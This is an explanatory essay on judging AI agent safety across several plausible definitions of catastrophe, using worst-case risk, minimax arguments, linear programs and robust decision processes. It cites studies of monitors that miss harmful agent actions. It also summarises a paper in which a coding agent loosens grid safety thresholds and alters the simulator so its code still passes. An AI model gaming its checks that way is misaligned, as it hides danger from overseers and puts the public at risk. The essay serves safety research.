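# Requiring an AI policy to be safe under every plausible judge of catastrophe

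## What is a catastrophe judge, and why consider more than one?

A catastrophe judge is a rule that classifies the complete record of what an AI agent did and observed as either a catastrophe or not. Given a judge, we can call an agent safe if the chance that it produces a record classified as a catastrophe is at most some small, fixed probability. This definition depends on having the right judge, which is hard to identify. People disagree about which events are catastrophic, legislators have changed the definition between drafts of a law, and automated judges miss much of the harm that agents do. One response is to require safety under every judge that could plausibly be correct.

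### Histories, policies and judges

Suppose an operator puts an AI agent in charge of a chemical plant. At each step the agent takes an action a (open a valve, raise the reactor temperature, message the shift supervisor) and receives an observation o (pressure readings, alarms, the supervisor's reply). The interaction history h lists every action and observation in order, a₁o₁a₂o₂ and so on to the last step.

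A policy, written π, is a rule, possibly random, that picks the next action from the history so far. The environment, written μ, is the process that produces the next observation from the history and the action. Here it consists of the pumps, the chemistry, the weather and the staff. Together they fix the probability of every history, which one finds by multiplying along the sequence:

P(h) = π(a₁) · μ(o₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁o₁) · μ(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) · …

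A judge J is a function with J(h) = 1 if the history is a catastrophe and J(h) = 0 if it is not. The risk of a policy under that judge is the total probability of the histories it marks:

risk of π under J = sum over all h of J(h) · P(h)

The policy is safe under J if this risk is at most the tolerance δ. If a history covers one year of operation and δ is 0.001, the operator accepts up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophic year. The judge gives a profitable year and a poor one the same mark if neither contains a catastrophe, so it is not a score for the agent to maximise.

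### Why the judge reads the whole history

In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) label whole trajectories as safe or unsafe because some violations occur only over a period of time. Their example is a vehicle whose average speed over a stretch of time exceeds a limit. Similarly, an industrial plant could keep each hourly discharge within bounds while the day's total poisons the groundwater. Labeling single states would be simpler, and they report that most earlier work on measuring the safety of learned policies does so.

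*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes another case, in which an office agent searches customer records, reads some emails, saves a working file and sends its team the summary they asked for through an external email service, with raw customer data still in it. Each step looks reasonable, but together they leak data. On 72 test records, 38 of which contained violations, a language model that judged each step alone caught 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the harmless records. A monitor that tracked the most sensitive data touched so far and the most powerful tool used caught 94.7% of the violations, with false alarms on 11.8% of the harmless records. The comparison favours the monitor, because much the same rules were used to label the records and to produce the monitor's readings. Still, when the language model was also shown the three latest actions,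 its detection rate rose only to 57.9%, and its false alarms increased too.

Other harms are delayed. An agent might bypass a pressure-relief interlock on Monday with no effect until the cooling fails on Thursday. The readings would look normal on Monday and like an equipment accident on Thursday, and only the record of the agent's actions would connect the two. *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,139 agent records, marks this delay by labeling the turn in each record where the first sign of danger appears and the turn after which the harm becomes irreversible.

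A rich enough description of the state would include the running total and the bypassed interlock, but a label on such states is effectively a label on histories. Formal work often labels histories directly. For example, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses a predicate that becomes true when a catastrophic sequence of actions has just occurred.

### Christiano's oracle

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a model of this kind in 2016, calling it "learning with catastrophes". An agent works through a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of its observations and actions. During training, the designers may show an oracle any transcript, real or invented, and the oracle reports whether it is catastrophic. In live use there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as failure.

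Christiano wanted the oracle to mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and the observations were plausible, meaning that one could fairly expect the agent to cope with them. Some such condition is necessary because, if the oracle judged transcripts by outcomes alone and the environment could do anything, some environment would lead the oracle to mark the transcript whatever the agent did, and no policy could pass.

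For a weak system, the oracle can be a person who reads transcripts. Christiano pointed out that this fails for powerful systems, whose actions may be catastrophic yet look harmless to a human. A plant agent that understands reaction chemistry better than its supervisors could order a dangerous change of catalyst that none of them would question. He proposed a judge more competent than the agent, consisting of a human with AI assistance and some method for finding out what the agent's actions really do. This remedy is demanding. It also doesn't cover the case where someone has several candidate oracles and cannot tell which is right, because the model contains only one oracle, whose answers are correct by definition.

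### Where doubt about the judge comes from

Part of the doubt is about which harms count as catastrophic. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a transparency law for developers of the largest AI models, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

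The amended version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same numbers and list, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois also set its thresholds at more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

This agreement is recent. New York's original text used the term "critical harm" and required at least 100 dead or seriously injured people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). An earlier draft of California's bill, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, set the casualty threshold at more than 100. A separate Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, sets it at 100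 or more.

Suppose the plant's agent locks its operators out of the control system and vents chlorine over a nearby street, seriously injuring seventy people but causing little property damage. This is a catastrophe under the current California and New York definitions, but not under New York's original definition, California's earlier draft or the separate Illinois bill. With exactly 100 victims, the older texts give different results, because "100 or more" includes that case and "more than 100" does not.

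Suppose the agent had instead stayed under its operators' control and supervision throughout, but misjudged a temperature, and the same 70 people had breathed the same gas. The current definitions would not cover this event, because it involves none of the three kinds of conduct. Both statutes also set a much lower threshold for a "critical safety incident", which includes a loss of control that injures one person. Legislators wrote these definitions to decide what companies must publish and report, not to instruct an agent. Still, the definitions show how much careful drafters can disagree, and how quickly they can change their minds, about where to set a threshold that a judge must also set.

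Drawing the line more precisely would not settle disagreements about values. Both statutes count harm to people and property, so a spill that kills every fish in a river counts only to the extent that it damages someone's property. A person could understand the numbers and still consider that spill catastrophic. Both statutes also exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and neither treats a fall in the value of equity as property damage. Each exclusion is a choice about whose losses, or which kinds of loss, matter, and reasonable people would make some of these choices differently.

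Even with the line and the values settled, a judge may fail to recognise harm. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compares two versions of a language-model judge. The first read the agent's record and final message. The second used read-only tools to inspect the files and settings the agent had left behind, without seeing the record. Of 127 real harms on which both versions gave a verdict, the first caught 60%, the second caught 78%, and at least one of them caught 86%. The second caught 33 harms that the first missed, and the first caught 10 that the second missed.

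In one example of the difference, an agent emails a slide deck to the group it was told to use. The record looks like routine internal mail, and only the membership list reveals an outside address. A single judge given both kinds of evidence missed more harms than the inspector did alone. The percentages depend heavily on the test environment (in one of the three, the reader of the record did slightly better), so they are a poor guide to how often a judge would err in a chemical plant. The finding that two sensible judges fail on different cases is more reliable.

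It also shows a limit of the definition of a judge used here. A judge is a function of the recorded history, so if two cases have identical records but people fell ill in only one, the judge gives the same result for both. The operator can narrow this gap by adding inspection results, such as groundwater samples, to the record.

### Doubt about the judge and doubt about the environment

Two engineers may agree on the probability of every possible history of the plant but disagree about which histories are catastrophes, which is a dispute about the judge. Two others may share a judge but disagree about how often a certain valve sticks, which is a dispute about the environment. More sensor data will help resolve only the dispute about the environment. The distinction is less clear when harm is hidden. Whether a leak made anyone ill is a fact about the world, but if the observations never reveal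 it, it becomes uncertainty about the judge's verdict on the recorded history.

The two kinds of doubt often differ in another way as well. The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, kept the word "risk" for uncertainty that one can measure and used "uncertainty" for the kind that one cannot. The sticking valve is a risk in his sense if the manufacturer has records of thousands of them. Whether the correct judge puts the line at 50 victims or at 100 is closer to the unmeasurable kind, which later writers call Knightian uncertainty. The operator can write down 70% for one line and 30% for the other, but no record of past cases stands behind those figures. (An environment can be Knightian too, if the process is new and has no track record.)

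### Optimising against one mistaken judge

An operator who picks only the most likely judge, accepting that it may be slightly off, takes a greater risk when the policy has been optimised. If nobody has optimised the policy, the judge's errors may do little damage.

Suppose the plant's output rises with the amount of gas it vents, and each history lasts one day. The correct judge marks a day as catastrophic if the plant vents more than 95 kilograms, but the operator installs a judge with a threshold of 100. A policy whose daily venting is spread evenly between 0 and 100 kilograms falls between the two thresholds on 5% of days. A policy optimised for the highest output without ever being marked by the installed judge vents exactly 100 kilograms every day. Its risk is 0 under the installed judge and 1 under the correct one. The installed judge has the same error in both cases, but the optimised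 policy vents an amount in the misjudged range every day because venting more increases output.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a more general form of this danger. Its agent maximises a proxy, a stand-in for what its designer wants. The agent already knows its environment perfectly, so better knowledge of the environment cannot solve the problem. In the paper's example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid, and its proxy rewards few outages and passing scores on simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that begin when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The number of outages falls, but the danger of a catastrophic blackout grows. This danger comes from the agent's competence, in the sense that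 an agent acting at random would be unlikely to get a change to the code accepted.

Marklund and his co-authors argue that patching the proxy to forbid both tricks would not make it safe, because there are too many possible tricks to list in advance. They prove a lower bound on the information a safe proxy must contain. The bound is roughly the number of bits needed to specify one safe outcome, times the number of safe outcomes the proxy must include because any particular one is rarely attainable. For a coding agent, they estimate this at millions or billions of terabytes.

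The bound assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. This is a strong assumption, since an engineer who knows that one explosion is bad knows a good deal about other explosions. A second version of the bound allows outcomes to form clusters within which the agent generalises perfectly, but it still assumes that the clusters are independent of one another. The size of the bound is therefore doubtful. The bound also concerns an objective that the agent maximises, whereas a judge only rules histories out. But the mechanism requires only that the agent has something to gain near the line and that the line is slightly in the wrong place, as in the vented gas example.

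The proposal is to accept a policy only if its risk is at most δ under every judge in a set of plausible judges, without assigning probabilities to the judges.

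## What does "safe under every judge" require?

A policy meets this requirement if its worst-judge risk, the largest risk that any single judge in the set assigns to it, is at most δ. A stricter reading of "safe under every judge" limits the any-judge risk, the chance that at least one judge marks the history as a catastrophe. Policies can rank in opposite orders under the two readings, as a small example shows.

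### A plant with two judges

Suppose the chemical plant has surplus chlorine to dispose of, and the operator finds two judges plausible. Judge A marks a year as a catastrophe if the plant seriously injures more than 50 people. Judge B puts that threshold at 100 people, but also marks any year in which the plant kills all the fish in the river. The agent has three policies to choose from:

- Policy 1 discharges the chlorine into the river. With probability 0.04 this kills the fish, but it never injures anyone.
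- Policy 2 vents the chlorine from a tall stack. With probability 0.04 the wind brings the gas down on a street and injures seventy people. The river stays clean.
- Policy 3 stores the chlorine in a tank. With probability 0.025 the tank bursts, which injures seventy people and also kills the fish.

The agent could also toss a fair coin at the start of the year, then follow policy 1 on heads and policy 2 on tails. The fish then die with probability ½ × 0.04 = 0.02, and the gas injures people with probability 0.02. (No operator would accept risks this large, but they keep the arithmetic short.)

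| Policy | Risk under A | Risk under B | Worst-judge risk | Any-judge risk | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (river) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 10 |
| 2 (stack) | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 3 (tank) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 3 |
| Coin toss between 1 and 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 8 |

The coin toss has the lowest worst-judge risk, and no single policy matches it. But its any-judge risk is 0.04, because the fish die in 2% of years and people get hurt in a different 2%. The tank's any-judge risk is lower, at 0.025, because A and B mark the same 2.5% of years.

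This overlap cannot be inferred from the risks under A and B alone. If the tank had two separate faults, one leaking into the river and one releasing gas, each with probability 0.025 and never in the same year, its risk would still be 0.025 under each judge. But its any-judge risk would be 0.05, and the coin toss would be better on both measures.

### How the measures are related

In symbols, with J ranging over the judge set:

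worst-judge risk of π = max over J of [ sum over h of J(h) · P(h) ]

any-judge risk of π = sum over h of [ max over J of J(h) ] · P(h)

A third measure, the weighted average risk, gives each judge a weight w(J), with the weights adding up to 1:

weighted average risk of π = sum over J of w(J) · (risk of π under J)

With only one judge, all three are the same number. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) use this single-judge form in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, where they call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if the system stays inside a safe set for the whole trajectory with probability at least 1 − δ. They contrast this with the more common approach of limiting the expected total of some penalty. A policy can meet such a limit even if every trajectory contains a violation, provided the violations are small enough in total. They point out that even one collision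 is unacceptable in driving.

With several judges, the measures stand in a fixed order. Take any history h and any judge J. The mark J(h) is at most the largest mark that any judge gives h, and that largest mark, being 0 or 1, is at most the sum of all the marks. Multiplying by P(h) and adding up over histories preserves both inequalities, so the risk under J is at most the any-judge risk, which is at most the sum of the risks. This holds for every J, including the one that assigns the largest risk, so

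worst-judge risk ≤ any-judge risk ≤ sum of the risks.

The worst-judge and any-judge risks are equal when one judge marks everything that any judge marks. If A and B differed only in their thresholds of 50 and 100 people, A would mark every year that B marks, and the operator could drop B. The operator needs both judges when each marks something that the other lets pass. The any-judge risk equals the sum of the judges' individual risks when no two judges mark the same history.

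With k judges, the sum is at most k times the worst-judge risk. An operator who wants an any-judge risk of at most δ can therefore hold each judge's risk to δ/k, or divide δ unevenly among the judges. Engineers face the same choice when they design systems for random conditions. *Event Constrained Programming* (Ovalle, Mazzadi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an individual chance constraint, which requires one requirement to be met with a given probability, from a joint one, which requires several to be met together with that probability.

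Dividing the tolerance is easy to compute but often too strict. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018) reports that it can be very conservative even with the best division, and cites earlier work that found this problem when the conditions tend to hold together. Policy 3 is such a case. It satisfies an any-judge limit of 0.025, but it fails however 0.025 is divided between A and B, because its probability of catastrophe is 0.025 under each judge.

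Ovalle and colleagues also allow other ways of combining conditions. For example, an operator with three judges could limit the probability that at least two of them mark the year. This would stop one eccentric judge from blocking a policy, but the operator would lose protection if that judge were right.

### Zero tolerance

For a finite set of judges, the differences between these requirements disappear when δ = 0. If the worst-judge risk is 0, every judge's risk is 0, and so is their sum. The any-judge risk lies between the worst-judge risk and the sum, so it is also 0. The weighted average is 0 too, and if every weight is positive, a weighted average of 0 implies that every judge's risk is 0.

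The set of judges has to be finite or countably infinite. Suppose a spill's volume is equally likely to be any real number between 0 and 1, and the set contains one judge for each number, which marks only a spill of exactly that volume. The risk under each judge is 0, but every spill has a judge that marks it, so the any-judge risk is 1.

*Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) proves a matching result for an agent that does not know which of several environments it is in. If every environment has positive weight, a strategy's average probability of success is 1 exactly when its probability of success is 1 in each environment. The proof also shows how this link weakens when success is not certain. For judges, if the smallest weight is d, an average risk of at most d × δ guarantees a risk of at most δ under every judge. With a smallest weight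 of 0.01, the operator would need an average risk a hundred times smaller than the tolerance to get this guarantee. A low average therefore does little to limit the risk under a judge that the operator considers unlikely.

Zero tolerance is rarely practical. For example, Ovalle and colleagues note that it may be impossible to build a power grid that stays within its limits in every possible storm, including the strongest hurricanes. Once the tolerance δ is positive, the operator has to decide which measure it applies to.

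### Which measure protects against what

Worst-judge risk is appropriate when one judge in the set is correct but the operator does not know which. If the set contains the correct judge (a property called coverage), the policy's risk under that judge is at most its worst-judge risk.

Any-judge risk protects against more. The correct judge might agree with A about gas and with B about rivers, and so be neither. If the correct judge marks only histories that at least one judge in the set marks, the policy's risk under it is at most the any-judge risk. The same bound holds if somebody chooses between the judges after seeing the year's record, as legislators might if they rewrote a definition in response to an accident. The formulas for the two measures differ only in whether one picks the judge before or after the history.

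Any-judge risk is also simpler mathematically, because it is the ordinary risk under a single strict judge that marks whatever A or B marks. Randomising can't lower it below that of the best single policy, because the any-judge risk of a lottery is the average of the any-judge risks of its policies. Worst-judge risk doesn't reduce to one judge, since B is the worst judge for policy 1 and A is the worst for policy 2.

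### Minimising the risk or limiting it

An operator could look for the policy with the lowest worst-judge risk, or for the policy with the highest reward among those whose worst-judge risk is at most δ. Chen and colleagues state the second problem for a single judge, where the goal is to maximise expected reward while keeping the policy (1 − δ)-safe.

In the plant, minimising the worst-case risk gives the even coin toss, with a reward of 8. If the tolerance is 0.03, the operator can instead follow policy 1 with probability 0.75 and policy 2 with probability 0.25. This raises the reward to 9, with risks of 0.01 under A and 0.03 under B. Minimising gives up the extra reward to reduce a risk that the operator already accepts. If the tolerance is 0.01, no policy passes, but minimising still returns the coin toss, whose risk is twice the tolerance.

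Minimising the worst-judge risk also leaves ties unresolved. A policy with risks of 0.02 under both judges ties with one with risks of 0.02 and 0.01, although the second is safer under one judge and no worse under the other. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, lecture notes on sequential decisions with uncertain models, Grand-Clément (2026) shows that worst-case optimisation can return a policy that is dominated in this way. He also shows that, under a mild condition, at least one of the tied policies is undominated and can be found by comparing the sums of their results.

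Adding judges can rule out policies but cannot permit new ones. A policy's maximum risk across the judges cannot fall when more are added, so any policy that passes with the larger set also passes with the smaller. For the same reason, the lowest achievable risk δ* cannot fall. If A were the only judge, policy 1 would have no risk. With B added and δ = 0.02, the even coin toss is the only permitted policy.

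Adding a judge makes no difference if, for example, it marks only some of the years that B marks. But a judge that marks every history gives every policy a risk of 1. A similar problem arises with environments in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023). If the worst case may be an environment in which every reward is zero, all policies look equally bad. The paper therefore turns to regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the environment.

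### The minimax theorem

To see why no policy in the plant can have a worst-judge risk below 0.02, put a weight w on judge A and 1 − w on judge B. The average risks are then:

- 0.04 × (1 − w) for policy 1
- 0.04 × w for policy 2
- 0.025 for policy 3

Someone who trusted these weights would pick the policy with the lowest average risk. Policy 1 has an average risk near 0 when w is close to 1, as does policy 2 when w is close to 0. The best policy's average risk is highest at w = ½, where policies 1 and 2 both average 0.02, so these are the least favourable weights.

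With equal weights, then, every policy has an average risk of at least 0.02, and so does every lottery over policies. The larger of two numbers is at least their average, so every worst-judge risk is at least 0.02. The coin toss has a worst-judge risk of exactly 0.02, so δ* = 0.02.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the two calculations always meet in this way if the judge set is finite, the agent has finitely many deterministic policies and it may randomise among them:

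min over π of (worst-judge risk of π) = max over w of [ min over π of (average risk of π under w) ]

The theorem applies because the average risk is linear in the weights and in the probabilities of the lottery. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a version for finitely many environments with finitely many states, actions and steps. Grand-Clément proves a version in which the agent knows how the environment behaves but not which rewards apply, which is closer to the problem of judges. The set of possible rewards can be infinite, as long as it is closed, bounded and convex (meaning that any mixture of two reward functions in the set is also in it).

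The equality holds only if the agent can randomise. If it had to choose one of the three policies outright, the lowest worst-judge risk would be the tank's 0.025, while the lowest average risk under the least favourable weights would still be 0.02.

### Maximin and Bayesian choice

Choosing by the worst case is often called maximin, because it maximises the minimum payoff. A Bayesian instead assigns probabilities to the judges and minimises the average risk. The theorem connects the two approaches, since the coin toss is also a best choice for a Bayesian who considers A and B equally likely.

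One remaining difference is that this Bayesian has no reason to toss the coin, because policy 1, policy 2 and every lottery between them have the same average risk of 0.02. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that some deterministic policy is always optimal for fixed weights, but such a policy need not solve the maximin problem. Here the Bayesian could choose policy 1 for its higher reward, and would then face a risk of 0.04 if B were correct.

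The other difference is where the weights come from. A Bayesian's weights are meant to express how plausible each judge is. An operator who gives A 70% and B 30% finds average risks of 0.012, 0.028 and 0.025 for the three policies, and picks policy 1. The least favourable weights instead depend on which policies are available. Suppose the plant builds a taller stack that halves the risk of policy 2 to 0.02. The least favourable weights become ⅔ on A and ⅓ on B, even though nobody has learned anything about which judge is right. The best lottery now follows policy 1 with probability ⅓ and policy 2 with probability ⅔, and its risk is about 0.013 under both judges.

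So the least favourable weights are useful as a certificate that no better policy exists, and should not be read as the operator's beliefs. Anyone can check that every policy averages at least 0.02 when the judges are weighted equally, without knowing how the operator found those weights.

### When a coin toss helps

Randomising lowers the worst-judge risk when different policies fail under different judges, but it doesn't help if one policy already does well under all of them. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) studies whether one strategy can satisfy several requirements at once, each with its own minimum probability. An operator could likewise set a separate tolerance for each judge. In the paper's introductory example, three actions reach two goals with probabilities (0.6, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5), and randomising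 gives any weighted average of these pairs. At best, randomising between the first two actions reaches each goal with a probability of about 0.34, so the agent should take the third action, which reaches each with a probability of 0.5. Likewise, the tank would beat the coin toss if its risk were below 0.02.

The agent doesn't need to flip a coin at the start of the year to choose a policy. Grand-Clément shows how to build a single random policy that produces every history with the same probability as a given lottery over policies. At each step, the agent weights the policies in the lottery by how probable each made the actions taken so far, then mixes their next actions in those proportions. In the plant, the agent chooses at random how to dispose of chlorine the first time. If it discharges into the river, it continues to do so, because policy 2 would never have taken that action. The policy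 therefore has to remember its past. Etessami and colleagues find more generally that strategies that must meet several requirements may need both randomness and memory.

The benefit also depends on the correct judge staying the same however the coin lands. If somebody could see the coin land and then choose the judge, they would choose B after heads and A after tails, and the risk would be 0.04 either way. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, make a related point about people who dislike unknown probabilities. In their example, someone who knows little about either city can bet on whether the temperature reaches 20°C in Athens, or make the same bet about Beijing. They argue that tossing a coin beforehand to choose the bet gives no protection, because the person faces an unknown probability whichever way it lands and now has two unfamiliar climates to think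 about. Tossing the coin after the temperatures are fixed, however, can even out the payoffs.

By this reasoning, the 0.02 in the plant looks less reassuring. It comes from averaging over the coin for each judge separately, then taking the worst average. An agent that recalculated after seeing heads would find a risk of 0.04 under B and might want to abandon the plan. But 0.02 is still the correct probability for the whole procedure, whichever judge is right, as long as the agent carries it through.

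Grand-Clément also raises a practical objection: randomising leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which can be hard to explain to the people who have to apply it. Residents near the stack might reasonably ask why a coin should decide whether they or the fish bear the risk. An operator could rule out randomising for this reason, but the lowest achievable risk at the plant would then rise from 0.02 to 0.025.

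### Turning doubt about the judge into doubt about the environment

Much of the theory of cautious agents deals with uncertainty about the environment. It can also apply to uncertainty about judges if a hidden verdict is added to each history h. Each judge J is given an environment μ_J that behaves exactly like the real environment μ until the last step, and then produces a verdict v = J(h) that the agent never sees. Catastrophe is defined as v = 1 in all these environments, so the policy's risk under J is the probability that v = 1 in μ_J. The worst risk over several judges in one environment therefore equals the worst risk over several environments under one rule.

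In the plant, μ_A and μ_B have the same pumps, weather and staff. If the fish die and nobody gets hurt, the verdict is 0 in μ_A and 1 in μ_B. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) similarly separates the reward the agent observes from a hidden performance function that determines how well it has really done. That model has one hidden function, while the construction here has one for each judge.

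Because the environments differ only in the hidden verdict, an agent cannot use experience to tell the judges apart. Suppose a Bayesian agent starts with a weight of 0.7 on A. μ_A and μ_B assign the same probability to any history it observes, so Bayes' rule leaves the weight at 0.7 no matter how long the agent operates.

In a card game described by Bordais and Raskin, by contrast, the player can learn. A deck holds two copies of one card and one copy of another, and the player must guess which card has two copies. A player who starts with a ¾ probability that it is card 2 raises this to 6/7 after drawing card 2. Guessing the card drawn wins ⅔ of the time with either deck, and a player who can return the card and redraw without limit can bring the chance of winning as close to 1 as they like. The draws are informative because their probabilities differ between the two decks, which is not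 true of any observation in the plant.

An example from Grand-Clément shows how much an agent can lose without feedback. The agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the agent does not know which. If it never sees the rewards, it can guarantee an average of at most ½ per step, by choosing at random. If it does see them, it can try one action and then stay with whichever gives 1. When each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, the guaranteed total is 5 without feedback and 9.5 with it.

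The same obstacle arises in monitored Markov decision processes, where an agent sees its rewards only some of the time. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem "hopeless" if every policy is optimal for some reward function that the agent cannot rule out, as when the agent never sees any rewards. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) assumes that each reward the agent can never observe takes its lowest possible value, then finds the best policy under that assumption.

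Without any restriction on the judges, this approach would treat every year at the plant as a catastrophe, because the agent never sees a verdict. All policies would then look equally bad. The worst case can guide a choice only if the judge set excludes most conceivable judges, and the agent's experience cannot exclude them. The operator needs information that depends on the verdict, such as a regulator's ruling on a hypothetical accident. If the agent observes that ruling, μ_A and μ_B can predict different records, and the agent can begin to learn which judge is correct.

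## How can a policy that satisfies every judge be computed?

If the environment is finite and the operator knows its probabilities, a linear program can find the best policy whose risk is at most δ under every judge. The program may be very large if there are many judges. The problem becomes much harder if the environment is also uncertain. The usual shortcut for uncertain environments overstates the risk when applied to judges.

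### Judges as monitors

A plant with ten possible actions and ten possible observations a day has 100³⁶⁵ possible one-year histories, so no computer can list them all with each judge's verdict. But many judges' verdicts can be computed by reading the history one step at a time, using very little memory. Such a judge is a finite-state monitor. It has a finite number of memory states, a rule that updates the memory after each action and observation, and a flag that is permanently set once the history becomes a catastrophe.

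Judge A's monitor counts seriously injured people from 0 to 50 and raises its flag at the 51st, which takes 52 memory states. Judge B's monitor counts to 100 and raises its flag at the 101st or if the fish die, which takes 102 states.

The operator then combines the environment and the monitors into one larger process, called their product. A state of the product consists of the environment's state (which the agent is assumed to observe), the memory state of every monitor, and the current step number. The risk under a judge is the probability that the year ends in a product state with that judge's flag up.

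### The linear program

Let x(s,a) be the expected number of times that the agent is in product state s and takes action a. Let start(s) be the probability that the year begins in s, and let r(s,a) be the reward for taking a in s. The program is:

maximise: sum over s and a of x(s,a) · r(s,a)

subject to:

- x(s,a) ≥ 0 for every s and a
- sum over a of x(s′,a) = start(s′) + sum over s and a of x(s,a) · P(s′ | s,a), for every s′
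- sum of x(s,a) over all final states s with J's flag up ≤ δ, for every judge J

The second line makes the values of x consistent, since the agent can be in a state only if it started there or arrived from another state. The third line limits the risk, with one constraint for each judge. (A final state has a single dummy action, which ends the year.) Once a solver has found the best x, the policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s,a) divided by the sum of x(s,b) over all actions b.

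The program uses visit counts because the risk is linear in them. The probability of a history is a long product of the policy's choice probabilities, so optimising those probabilities directly is much harder.

Grand-Clément gives a program of this form for an agent that knows its environment but has a finite list of possible reward functions, with one constraint per function. A judge can be written as a reward function that gives −1 if the judge's flag is up at the end. Grand-Clément also proves that, when the environment is the same throughout the list, policies that look only at the current state can achieve every combination of results that any policy can. In the product, the agent therefore needs no memory beyond what the monitors store.

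For the plant's chlorine, the whole program fits on a few lines. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the probabilities of using the river, the stack and the tank:

maximise: 10x₁ + 6x₂ + 3x₃

subject to:

- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1, with none of them negative
- 0.04x₂ + 0.025x₃ ≤ δ (judge A)
- 0.04x₁ + 0.025x₃ ≤ δ (judge B)

With δ = 0.03, the solution is x₁ = 0.75 and x₂ = 0.25, which is the lottery with a reward of 9 from the previous section. To find the lowest achievable risk, the operator replaces δ with a variable t and minimises t, which gives 0.02. The solver's dual solution, a set of multipliers for the constraints, puts a weight of ½ on each judge. These are the least favourable weights, so the same calculation produces the certificate that no policy has a lower risk.

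The difficulty is the size of the product. With n environment states, T steps, b actions and k monitors of m memory states each, the program can have n · T · b · mᵏ variables. Ten judges whose monitors have 50 memory states each give about 10¹⁷ combined memory states, not counting the states of the environment.

The number of combinations that can occur is often much smaller than the product, because judges that track the same things can share memory. Multiplying gives 52 × 102 = 5,304 combinations for A and B, but only 153 can occur, since both monitors count the same injured people. There is no such reduction when judges track unrelated things, such as injuries, mercury in the groundwater, and who holds the passwords.

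### Zero tolerance

With a finite judge set and δ = 0, a policy passes only if it never produces a history that any judge marks. The operator can check whether such a policy exists by working backwards through the product:

1. Collect all the states in which at least one flag is up.
2. Strike out every action that has any chance of leading into this collection.
3. Add to the collection every non-final state that has no actions left.
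4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

If the starting state stays out of the collection, any policy that uses only the surviving actions satisfies every judge, and it need not randomise. Otherwise no policy satisfies them all. The plant is in the second case because all three ways of disposing of the chlorine can go wrong.

This procedure requires only the set of possible outcomes, not their probabilities. Raskin and Sankur (2018), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, note that staying safe with probability 1 is the same as staying safe in every run that can occur. This is because a violation happens after finitely many steps, so if one can happen at all, it has a positive probability. An engineer who knows that the tank can burst can therefore run the test without knowing how often it bursts.

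### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that moves between states with known probabilities, which depend only on its current state and action. The product above is an example. A robust Markov decision process replaces the known probabilities with a set of possible ones, called an uncertainty set, and the goal is to find the policy with the best worst case. Grand-Clément traces the idea to 1973 and credits two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, with the version that much later work builds on.

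Those papers made the problem tractable by assuming that the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the worst case can be chosen separately at each state or step. Suppose the plant has an inlet valve and an outlet valve, and each sticks with a probability between 1% and 3%. If the two probabilities can vary independently within that range, the set is rectangular. If both valves come from the same faulty batch and share one unknown probability, the set is not rectangular, because fixing the value for one valve also fixes it for the other.

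With a rectangular set, the operator can use a robust Bellman equation. Let V(s) be the smallest worst-case probability of catastrophe from state s onward, and let U(s) be the set of possible transition probabilities out of s. Then V(s) = 1 if the flag is up, V(s) = 0 if the year has ended without a flag, and otherwise

V(s) = min over π of max over P in U(s) of [ sum over a and s′ of π(a | s) · P(s′ | s,a) · V(s′) ]

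The operator starts at the last step, where V is known, and works back to the first. Each state requires only a small calculation about the next step, so the operator doesn't have to search through whole policies or environments.

### Why a judge set is usually not rectangular

Although the hidden-verdict construction turns each judge into an environment, the robust Bellman equation does not apply to judges because it requires a rectangular set. A rectangular set that contains judges A and B must also contain a hybrid that follows A in spring and B in autumn. The set of judges does not contain this hybrid, because if one judge in the set is correct, it is correct all year.

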